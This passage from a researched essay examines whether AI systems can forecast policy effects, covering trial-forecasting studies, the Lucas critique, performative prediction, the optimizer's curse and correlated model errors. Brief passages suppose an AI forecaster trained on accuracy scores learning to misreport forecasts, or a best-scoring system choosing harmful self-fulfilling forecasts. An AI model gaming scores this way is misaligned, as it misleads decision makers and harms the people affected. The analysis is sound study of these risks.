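Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku on data from a trial of 11 climate interventions with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models' simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same error as simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

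These models are small and old, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current systems. The finding that realistic answers are a poor sign of accurate effects could stay relevant for longer. Simulated effects were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (correlation 0.10). When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the errors in the simulated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

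The errors were largest for behaviour. People's beliefs about the climate were only weakly correlated with whether they took action in the human data (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data. A forecaster that made the same mistake about nutrition would expect mothers who learn about feeding to feed their children differently, but mothers in Bangladesh often couldn't act on what they had learned.

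### Forecasting trials from their plans

The strongest evidence of AI's skill comes from asking models to predict effects directly. Vivalt did this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, using plans that economists had registered publicly before their results came out. Each model received a plan and a precise question, such as how many percentage points a discount would add to the share of visitors who buy something. The models could not search the web, and each answered only questions about papers that appeared after its training data ended.

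The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from the 21 papers that came out from May 2026 onwards. The table compares Astra's errors, in standard deviations, with those of simpler methods.

| Method | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
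| Always predict zero | not reported | not reported | 0.040 |
| Average of other studies of the same programme | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The last row comes from Vivalt's 2020 data, so it describes different studies with larger effects. When Vivalt rescaled those effects to the same typical size as the new ones, the mean squared error fell to 0.035, which is still higher than Astra's, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The comparison with predicting zero is more straightforward because both methods were tested on the same questions, and Astra's squared error was 47% lower.

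Even a perfect forecaster would have missed some of these results, because trial results contain random noise. For papers that reported standard errors, Vivalt subtracted this noise, and Astra's mean squared error fell from 0.024 to 0.015, so noise made up more than a third of Astra's apparent error on those papers.

The models' predictions were also much less exaggerated than GPT-4's had been. When Astra's prediction was 0.10 SD higher, the actual result was 0.086 SD higher on average. For two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it was 0.086 and 0.090 SD higher. Each model also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 74.7% to 82.9% of the time. Those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, were too narrow and contained it only 65.3% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width gave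 some indication of how hard the result was to predict.

The models might have seen some of the results during training despite their cut-off dates. Vivalt asked them to report any results they remembered. They reported none for papers in the sample, but did for some papers that Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had predicted best, up to half of the sample. The models' predictions were still more accurate than the average effect in the remaining papers, so a few leaked results couldn't explain the finding.

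Some plans contained useful clues, and 611 of Astra's 862 questions came from three papers whose plans included findings from a pilot. Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, so these three had less influence than their share of the questions. Leaving them out raised Astra's mean squared error only slightly, to 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers.

### How well people forecast the same kind of result

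Vivalt did not ask human forecasters these questions, so the study doesn't show that AI answers them better than people do. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 human forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated treatment effects on average, as GPT-4 did, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the result.

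Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some people forecast consistently well, and DellaVigna and Vivalt call them superforecasters.

This weakens the case for trusting the ministry's advisers over the system. A nutrition economist's training seems to add little to a forecast of a nutrition trial, and a minister who listens to the most confident adviser may be choosing the wrong one. However, expertise in a field is different from local knowledge. A nurse with no economics training who has worked in the target districts for 20 years could know that nobody visits the households each week.

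### Why forecasting a new trial tests transfer

A defender of premise 2 can best answer the objection that the system's evidence comes from elsewhere by citing these results. When a model forecasts a trial with unpublished results, all its evidence about the effect comes from other places, times or programmes, except for whatever the trial's plan contains. Vivalt's sample includes a trial of AI-assisted maths teaching in Sierra Leone, one of savings and health behaviour in Kenya, and one of training to reduce food waste in hotels and restaurants in Cusco, Peru. To forecast such trials well, a model has to judge how far its earlier evidence applies, so a good record on many of them shows that it has transferred evidence successfully.

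The reply also covers unrecorded conditions. Suppose a model's ranges would contain 80% of results without hidden obstacles, but such obstacles push the result outside the range in three trials out of ten. The ranges would then contain only 0.7 × 80% = 56% of results. The recent models' ranges contained 75% to 83%, so either such obstacles were uncommon in these trials or the models had made their ranges wide enough to allow for them. Since the places in the sample also differed from one another, it is not enough for a critic to say that every place is different.

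This record also measures skill at causal forecasting, unlike a record on ForecastBench. Almost all of Vivalt's papers report randomized experiments, so the models had to predict treatment effects, a test that the forecaster in the tutoring example would have failed.

A record of accurate forecasts is much stronger evidence than Cartwright and other critics of trials faced when they argued from single examples. The forecaster doesn't have to list every support factor, and nobody has to understand how it reached its number. If a system had forecast hundreds of programmes like the ministry's in similar countries, and its errors were small, it would be unreasonable to reject its next forecast just because the programme had never run in that country.

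### Where the record stops

Researchers choose the sites for trials and usually supervise the work or have a capable partner do it, whereas a ministry has to use the staff it has, in every district. In Vivalt's 2019 slides, programmes that governments ran had effects about 0.08 SD smaller, which is more than Astra's median error of 0.053 SD. A model could forecast a trial of counselling almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a national programme, as someone who relied on the first trial of Kenyan contract teachers would have been. If it subtracted 0.08 SD from every forecast for a government, its forecasts would be too low for well-run ministries and still too high for badly run ones.

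Trials also take place in an unusual set of countries. Pritchett and Sandefur cite research showing that most of the money for large trials in development economics and political science goes to a few places that are relatively peaceful, democratic and very poor. A district where no organisation could deliver the programme is unlikely to have a trial, so a model will probably have no trial results from it.

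Vivalt also selected studies with detailed plans and acknowledges that these may be the easiest to forecast. The models tended to do better on studies with longer plans, though not in every group. The people who wrote those plans had often visited the sites, found partners and surveyed participants, so a plan can contain the kind of local knowledge that the ministry lacks. In Cusco, for example, the models received figures from a survey of the firms done before the training began. The ministry could fill in some of this missing knowledge by doing the same work and describing its own districts, clinics and staff to the system in equal detail.

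The questions were selected as well as the papers. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions from 39 plans, but most had no matching number in the published papers. After further checks on units and wording, about one in ten remained. The models' accuracy on outcomes that researchers planned to measure but did not report is unknown.

A few papers account for much of the error. Leaving out a single paper could lower Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to as little as 0.018. Since each of the 21 papers has equal weight, the worst-predicted paper must have contributed about a fifth of the total, with a root-mean-square error of around 0.3 SD. A government whose programme turned out like that one would face an error several times the median of 0.053 SD.

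An unusually wide range can be a sign that the ministry's programme is one of these cases, and the ministry could then look for the missing facts before spending money. But a model widens its range only if something in the description makes the result look uncertain. If the foreign trials depended on weekly visits that no account mentions, the model may give a narrow range around the wrong number.

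## Policies and forecasts that change what they predict

The weekly visits by health workers began before any ministry took an interest in counselling, so somebody could have recorded them. Other obstacles don't exist until a government acts. Even a complete description of the ministry's country on the day of the forecast could be out of date a year later, because the policy or the forecast itself had changed how people behave.

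### When people adapt to a policy

The economist Robert Lucas published the best-known version of this worry in 1976. In Cartwright's account of the Lucas critique, a government that tries to exploit a causal relation is likely to disturb the preferences and habits that produced it, so the relation may stop holding.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose workers agree their wages a year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour is cheap and employers hire more people. In an imaginary country,

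unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades inflation goes up and down at random around 2%, so everyone expects 2%. A forecaster who has never thought about expectations finds that a simpler equation fits every year perfectly:

unemployment = 7% − 0.5 × inflation

The government wants 5% unemployment. The forecaster's equation implies that 4% inflation would achieve this, so the central bank aims for 4% inflation every year and reaches that target.

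| Period | Inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year before the policy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| First year of the policy | 4% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Later years | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

The policy works for a year. Workers then come to expect 4% inflation and ask for higher wages, so unemployment returns to 6% and the country is left with more inflation. While everyone expected 2%, the two equations gave identical predictions, so no amount of data from those decades could have shown the forecaster which one was right.

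This problem affects some policies much less than others. A child's body absorbs iron from flour in the same way whatever the government intended. A feeding programme is more vulnerable because families can change their meals in response, as many did in Bangladesh. Cartwright notes that Chicago economists used the critique to argue against government intervention in general, but the example supports a narrower conclusion. The equation that includes expectations still holds after the policy begins, so a forecaster who knew it and how workers form their expectations could have predicted the return to 6%.

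### California's smaller classes

A large policy can also change the conditions it operates under. In the late 1980s, Tennessee's Student-Teacher Achievement Ratio (STAR) experiment was a randomized trial of small classes in the early years of school, with about seven fewer pupils than the other classes. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, cite an estimate that the smaller classes raised kindergarten test scores by 0.20 SD. They add that many pupils moved or left during the trial and others replaced them, which makes the results for later grades less certain.

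*Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) reports that laws on class size became especially popular after STAR. At least 24 states have required or encouraged limits. California acted in the summer of 1996, cutting classes from about 30 pupils to 20 in kindergarten through third grade (roughly ages five to nine), at a cost of more than $1 billion a year.

A school that cuts its class size from 30 pupils to 20 needs three teachers where it used to need two. The reform created 25,000 teaching posts in its first two years, and many went to people who had never taught or weren't fully certified. Some experienced teachers left poor parts of Los Angeles for new posts in richer areas. STAR could not have shown any of this, because it compared small and large classes while teacher quality stayed the same.

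The effect was hard to measure because California had no statewide tests before the 1997–98 school year, so researchers couldn't compare scores from before and after the change. Jepsen and Rivkin instead compared grades and years within the same school. For example, if a school's third-grade classes shrank in 1998 and its fourth-grade classes did not, they could check whether third-grade scores rose more than fourth-grade scores, after allowing for statewide changes.

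They found that having ten fewer pupils in a class raised scores by about 0.10 SD in maths and 0.06 SD in reading. Having a first-year teacher rather than one with at least two years' experience lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07 SD. A child who moved from a class of 30 with an experienced teacher to a class of 20 with a new one therefore gained nothing in maths and may have lost a little in reading.

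The rush to hire cancelled only a small part of the reform's benefits, because most children didn't get a first-year teacher. In 1997–98, about 12% of teachers in second to fourth grade were in their first year. Even if the reform had caused every one of those appointments, the average loss in maths would have been 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 SD, far less than the gain of 0.10 SD. In Jepsen and Rivkin's simulation, changes in teachers' experience and certification cancelled about 8% of the gain in maths by 1997–98, and about 12% in the poorest schools. Four years later, when only 6% of teachers were in their first year, they cancelled about 3%.

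These figures could be too low, since experience and certification explain little of what makes a good teacher. Jepsen and Rivkin looked for signs that teachers hired in years of heavy recruitment were worse in other ways and found almost none, but the heaviest recruitment came before their data began. An earlier version of the study, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, reported that worse teaching had partly or fully offset the benefits of smaller classes in schools with mostly Black pupils. A forecaster that had read only that version would have overestimated the problem.

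The small size of the gain from smaller classes is more surprising. STAR raised scores by 0.20 SD with classes smaller by seven pupils. Scaled to California's reduction of ten, that gives about 0.29 SD, roughly three times California's gain in maths. The comparison is rough because the tests and grades differed. The units also differed, which makes California's gain look larger than it would in STAR's units, because Jepsen and Rivkin measured effects against the spread of school averages, which is narrower than the spread of pupils' scores.

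Inexperienced teachers can't explain this gap, because the estimate of 0.10 SD already controls for teachers' experience and certification. Jepsen and Rivkin suggest that schools may have struggled to find enough classrooms, or that more pupils were in classes that mixed two grades. Schools mixed grades to keep classes within the limit of 20, and another researcher found that this lowered scores. If they are right, part of the shortfall came from schools adapting to the rule, the kind of response Lucas had in mind.

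A good forecaster in 1996 could have worked out how many teachers California would need and lowered its estimate of the gains to allow for their inexperience. The mixed classes and the Kenyan teachers' union's campaign would have been harder to foresee. California's reform still wasn't useless, because scores rose, though not necessarily by enough to justify spending more than $1 billion a year.

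### Forecasts that change behaviour

People can react to a forecast, just as people in California reacted to a law. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate, and each extra percentage point in the bank's forecast leads it to raise the rate enough to add half a point to defaults. If *p* is the forecast,

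default rate = 10% + 0.5 × *p*

The bank first forecasts a 10% default rate, sets its interest rates accordingly, and sees 15% of borrowers default. It retrains its model on the new data, forecasts 15%, and sees 17.5% default. After several more rounds, the forecast settles at 20%, which matches the actual default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. Retraining leaves it unchanged because no other forecast would have been more accurate for the outcomes it produces. Yet half of the defaults now happen because of the higher interest rates.

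There may also be several stable forecasts, and the most accurate one can be the worst for the people concerned. For example, donors might fund the ministry's counselling programme only if its forecast chance of success is at least 50%. If the programme has a 90% chance with their money and a 5% chance without it, forecasts of 90% and 5% would both be correct.

| Forecast | Donors' response | Actual chance of success | Expected Brier score |
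|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Fund the programme | 90% | 0.09 |
| 5% | Withdraw | 5% | 0.05 |

The pessimistic forecast scores better because failure without money is easier to predict than success with it. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error after people have responded to it. Here that would be a forecast close to 5%, which would lead to the failure of a programme that could have worked. An honest forecaster wouldn't necessarily choose that forecast, but a developer who kept whichever system scored best could end up with a system that would.

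A forecast can't affect people if nobody acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, goes too far in claiming that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. Most of the AI forecasts in ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests probably changed nothing, and the trials in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* did not depend on the models' forecasts. This matters for premise 2 because AI systems have earned their records mostly where their forecasts had no influence, and their forecasts gain influence when a government starts to follow their advice.

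Influence can also make a forecaster's record look better than it should. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people played a game five times against an AI that was supposed to predict whether they would take one box or two. In the standard version of this game, known as Newcomb's problem, one box contains money only if the predictor expected the player to leave the other box behind. When the AI predicted "two boxes" every time, it became significantly more accurate over the rounds because the players changed their behaviour, even though the AI did not learn from them. Someone who saw only its rising accuracy might have thought the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices.

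### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Hospitals often use forecasts to decide who gets a treatment, and a forecast of a bad outcome can then bring that outcome about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get it. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

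Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so its model correctly learned to forecast survival rates of 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones.

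Doctors often judge such a model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who survived a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides | After retraining |
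|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast survival, fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC and Brier score both improve. The model now ranks patients better because withdrawing the treatment has widened the difference between the groups.

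Calibration gives only a brief warning. Once the model starts deciding treatment, patients given a 40% chance of survival survive 20% of the time. The hospital might take this for ordinary model drift and retrain the model, which would make it perfectly calibrated again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model can be well calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where the treatment has no effect. A loss of calibration therefore shows that the model has changed outcomes, but not whether it has made them better or worse.

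A helpful model can look bad for the same reason. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is about to have a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The doctors give fluids and steroids, which prevent the fall, so the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. A hospital that kept only its best-scoring models might then withdraw it.

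The deaths in these examples are hypothetical. The proofs also assume only two types of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. But doctors do use prognostic scores to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit, for instance in small cell lung cancer. Similarly, if a ministry sent nutrition workers only to the districts where it expected the most children to be well nourished, children in the other districts would do badly, as forecast.

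The hospital in the radiotherapy example based treatment on how patients would fare, when it should have considered how much the treatment would help them. A causal forecast would have given 60% with or without radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with it or 20% without it for fast-growing ones. The hospital would then have known whom to keep treating. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models of this kind, but note that such models need detailed data, preferably from randomized trials.

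### Forecasting the reaction

A defender of premise 2 can reply that people's reactions can be forecast too. A good enough system would predict how workers, schools and donors will respond, include those responses in its estimate, and look for a forecast that remains true when people act on it.

Economists have long debated whether such a forecast exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a true forecast can exist even when people react to it. The basic idea is that if the chance of an event changes smoothly with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point, because the chance can't be below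 a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. In the bank example, they are equal at 20%.

If people's reactions are abrupt, there may be no forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example in which every possible forecast is wrong. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and prevents it. Otherwise the government does nothing and the outbreak happens.

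Their solution is to forecast the outcome of each action separately, in this case a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government decides. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's action. If the announcement also frightened people into staying at home, there might be no outbreak even without distancing. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual scoring rules, including Brier's, don't generally reward correct forecasts when forecasts influence outcomes. The donor example shows how that can happen.

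Perdomo shows that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that stay calibrated when people act on them, even if people react abruptly. The forecaster must repeatedly issue forecasts, observe the outcomes and adjust, but it doesn't need a theory of how people react. The guaranteed bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the bound takes four times as many observations. A hospital that sees thousands of patients a year could do this, but a ministry that launches a national nutrition programme once and waits years for the result could not.

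Perdomo points out that the forecasts this method finds can also be useless. In the Covid example, a forecaster could toss a coin each winter and announce 49% or 51%. An outbreak would follow every forecast of 49% and no forecast of 51%, so outbreaks would happen about half the time. The forecaster would look well calibrated on any check too coarse to separate 49% from 51%, but its forecasts would give no useful warning.

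When nobody can issue forecasts repeatedly, a system has to learn from past policies how people react. Vivalt's results give some reason for confidence, since models that forecast trial results well must often predict how people will respond to an offer or a lesson. But trials rarely show what happens when a whole country gets the programme at once. The organisers of a trial in 200 villages can hire counsellors from among the best candidates without affecting the labour market. A national programme might need a hundred times as many counsellors, and the forecaster would have to estimate how good the last few thousand hired would be.

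The best evidence on that would come from a similar programme that another government had already expanded to a similar size. In 1996 California had evidence from STAR, which couldn't show how a statewide programme would affect the supply of teachers. States that cut class sizes later could study California, although Jepsen and Rivkin's final results didn't appear until 2009. The ministry would have better evidence if another country had already offered counselling nationwide and measured the effect. If no other country had, even a system that had read everything would have to guess how families, health workers and donors would react.

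## Choosing the highest forecast, and errors that are never scored

A system that allowed for everyone's reactions would still have to compare many programmes and recommend one. Choosing the programme with the highest forecast introduces another error, even when the forecasts are right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the ministry asks about 20 programmes, each of which would really have an effect of 0.05 SD. The system's forecasts are right on average, but each misses by a random amount, and these errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 SD. That is about the size of GPT-6 Astra's average miss on trials. The ministry picks the programme with the highest forecast. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 times their standard deviation, so the highest forecast averages

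0.05 + 1.87 × 0.10 = 0.24 SD

This is nearly five times the true effect. If a better system halves the errors, the highest forecast averages 0.05 + 1.87 × 0.05 = 0.14 SD, which is still nearly three times the true effect. If a programme needs an effect of 0.10 SD to justify its cost, none of the 20 is worth funding, but the ministry will usually fund one with either system.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. The disappointment grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it averages 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors for three equally good options and about twice the standard deviation for 30. For 1,000 options it would be 3.24 times. A system that halved its errors but considered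 1,000 programmes would therefore forecast 0.21 SD for the one it chose, so the larger number of programmes would undo most of the improvement from halving the errors.

The curse is weaker when some programmes really are better than others. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation, when three options have true values one error standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 error standard deviations, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are two apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. So if three programmes have true effects 0.10 SD apart, halving the errors from 0.10 to 0.05 SD cuts the average disappointment from 0.054 to about 0.011 SD, a reduction of 80%.

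A ministry may have chosen well even if its policy does worse than forecast. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), choosing by the raw estimates consistently gave the lowest regret, even though those estimates often exaggerated the winner's effect. If all the forecasts are equally uncertain, the main danger is that the ministry pays for a policy that isn't worth its cost.

The ranking itself is less reliable when some forecasts are more uncertain than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a simulation in which speculative charity projects were as good as well-studied ones on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects nearly doubled the average number of lives saved.

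The ministry's most uncertain forecasts will often be for programmes that researchers have tested only in very different countries. If the ministry picks the programme with the highest forecast, it will tend to favour programmes whose evidence is least likely to transfer.

### Shrinking forecasts towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a prior, which describes how large the effects of such programmes usually are and how much they vary. If the effects and the errors both follow bell curves,

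adjusted forecast = prior average + *s* × (forecast − prior average)

*s* = (spread of true effects)² / [(spread of true effects)² + (spread of errors)²]

Suppose true effects average 0.05 SD and vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. Then the shrinkage factor *s* is 0.2, and a forecast of 0.24 SD shrinks to 0.09. If a rival programme has a forecast of 0.16 SD and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, its *s* is 0.5. Its forecast shrinks to about 0.11, so it now ranks first.

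Some forecasters already do most of this shrinking. The newest models' forecasts in Vivalt's study needed only another 10% to 14%. If their average forecast was also right, a programme forecast at 0.24 SD, among programmes averaging 0.05, would on average fall short of its forecast by only about 0.03. The example of 20 identical programmes therefore overstates the error for current models. If effects averaged 0.24 SD whenever a system forecast 0.24, that forecast would need no correction, however widely the individual results varied.

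But a prior or a calibration record from the wrong setting can mislead the ministry. Suppose the prior comes from trials that charities ran abroad, where effects averaged 0.15 SD, while similar programmes run by the ministry average 0.05. With *s* at 0.2, the forecast of 0.24 shrinks only to 0.17, nearly twice the correct figure of 0.09. If the ministry trusted the forecast less, it would set *s* lower and give the faulty prior more weight.

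At Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues developed a method that is less sensitive to the choice of prior (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2025). A company that runs many experiments on its own platform can also learn from them how large the effects usually are. A ministry that has rarely measured the effects of its programmes would have to rely on judgement, as the charity evaluator GiveWell seems to when it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the result may not replicate.

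Greater skill therefore reduces the optimizer's curse, and the curse disappears if the system is well calibrated for the programmes and places the ministry is choosing between.

### Forecasts for the options not taken

If the ministry adopts counselling, nobody finds out what cash would have achieved. Suppose the system forecasts an effect of 0.12 SD for counselling and 0.02 for cash, and the true effects are 0.12 and 0.20. The ministry chooses counselling, evaluates it carefully, finds an effect of 0.12 and concludes that the system is excellent. If the system had forecast 0.30 for cash, the ministry would have tried cash and discovered the error. Overestimating a programme's effect tends to get it chosen and tested, so these errors are much easier to discover than underestimates, which can go unnoticed for decades.

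*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how paying forecasters for accuracy can make this worse. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of making a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts only for improving the forecast of the option it chooses.

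If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead corrects the solar forecast and falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert can then expect a reward for the correction, despite thinking solar is the worse investment. Training an AI system on such scores could reward the same behaviour.

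Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honest forecasts of every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The same is true of a single expert, with rare exceptions. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the option it concerns. Suppose the ministry takes the top option with 98% probability and each of two others with 1%. A score for one of the others is then multiplied by 100, which exactly offsets the 1% chance that the option is chosen. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked ones carry more weight.

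The price is that the ministry must sometimes adopt a programme it believes is worse. In the earlier table of forecasts, counselling prevented 15,000 more cases of stunting than cash and 38,000 more than iron in flour. Judged by stunting alone, giving cash and iron a 1% chance each costs

0.01 × 15,000 + 0.01 × 38,000 = 530 cases on average

One time in a hundred, however, the minister would have to choose iron and explain why 38,000 more children would be stunted. A minister might well refuse, and if forecasters expect a refusal, they lose the incentive to be honest. Smaller probabilities reduce the expected harm to children, but they also make the rewards more erratic and increase the most the decision maker might have to pay, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*.

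A ministry that won't choose at random can still ask an expert for a recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the ministry can then reliably reward the expert for naming the best option and for saying how valuable it will be, but not for any other detail about its results. It can do this by giving the expert something like shares in the project. If it instead rewarded accuracy about the recommended programme, it would encourage the expert to recommend programmes with predictable results, including predictable failures, as in the donor example.

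Wang and Pfeiffer suggest scoring forecasts against separate evidence that the decision maker already holds. The ministry could keep the results of a small study private and ask forecasters to predict them. Their reward would then not depend on which programme the ministry adopted. The method worked in a simulation, but it needs evidence that indicates which programme will succeed. Vivalt's trials can also be used to score a system's forecasts whatever the ministry decides, but only for the places where researchers ran them.

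A more skilled system will make smaller errors about the rejected options, but the ministry still won't be able to see them, because it will see the results of only the programmes the system recommends.

### One system advising many governments

Other governments could fill this gap by choosing different programmes, but they may all consult the same system. Suppose 20 governments each adopt a type of programme their adviser recommends, and any adviser has a 20% chance of being wrong about it.

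| | 20 independent advisers | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of no failures | 1% | 80% |
| Chance of at least 10 failures | 0.3% | 20% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | about 1 in 95 trillion | 20% |

Each government faces the same 20% risk of failure whether it uses the shared system or an independent adviser, so none has a reason of its own to avoid the shared system. Sharing is worse overall if 20 failures at once are more than 20 times as bad as one, for example because donors can rescue a few programmes but not all of them. With independent advisers, the governments that fail can also usually copy one that succeeded. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate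 but independent judgements would.

Human advisers are not fully independent either. They read many of the same trials, and the World Bank promoted similar nutrition projects in several countries before any AI system could advise it. Even if only half of the 20% risk comes from a mistake that all the advisers share, the chance that every programme fails is still about 10%. But many errors about transfer are local, as when disease killed chickens in Honduras but did not ruin the same programme in Peru.

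Forecasting systems from different companies may be less independent than they seem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and called them "a single oracle with noise". The correlation exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors, even though neither has made a mistake.

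Exam questions avoid this problem because their answers are already known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

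*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models agree too much depends on what they are compared with. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail together without having influenced each other. This is a good reason not to attribute all of the correlation to shared training data. But the distinction doesn't help the 20 governments much, because programmes that are hard for every system to assess would still fail together.

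Some models do add independent information. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five models they tested, but leaving it out hurt the combined forecast most because its forecasts differed more from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. A government that wants a second opinion should therefore look for an adviser that makes different mistakes, even if it is slightly less accurate.

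Greater skill makes a shared failure less likely, but doesn't reduce the number of countries it affects. If 20 countries follow the same advice and its chance of error falls from 20% to 5%, the expected number of countries where the policy fails falls from four to one, but any error still affects all 20. More governments may also follow a better system, so an error could affect more countries.

### Accurate forecasts of the wrong outcome

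Premise 3 was that the option the system ranks first is best by the values of those affected. This can be false even if every forecast is correct. In Bangladesh, a forecast that counselling would increase mothers' knowledge of nutrition would have been correct. A system that ranked options by their effect on knowledge would have put counselling far above handing out rice, although rice would probably have saved lives more cheaply.

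A badly chosen outcome can also make a programme look worse than it is. A perfect forecaster of the four main outcomes in the English nurse trial might have advised against the programme. But if the visited children's slightly better school results were not due to chance, a parent who cared most about school might reasonably have wanted a nurse. Better forecasts of birthweight or smoking would not have revealed that benefit.

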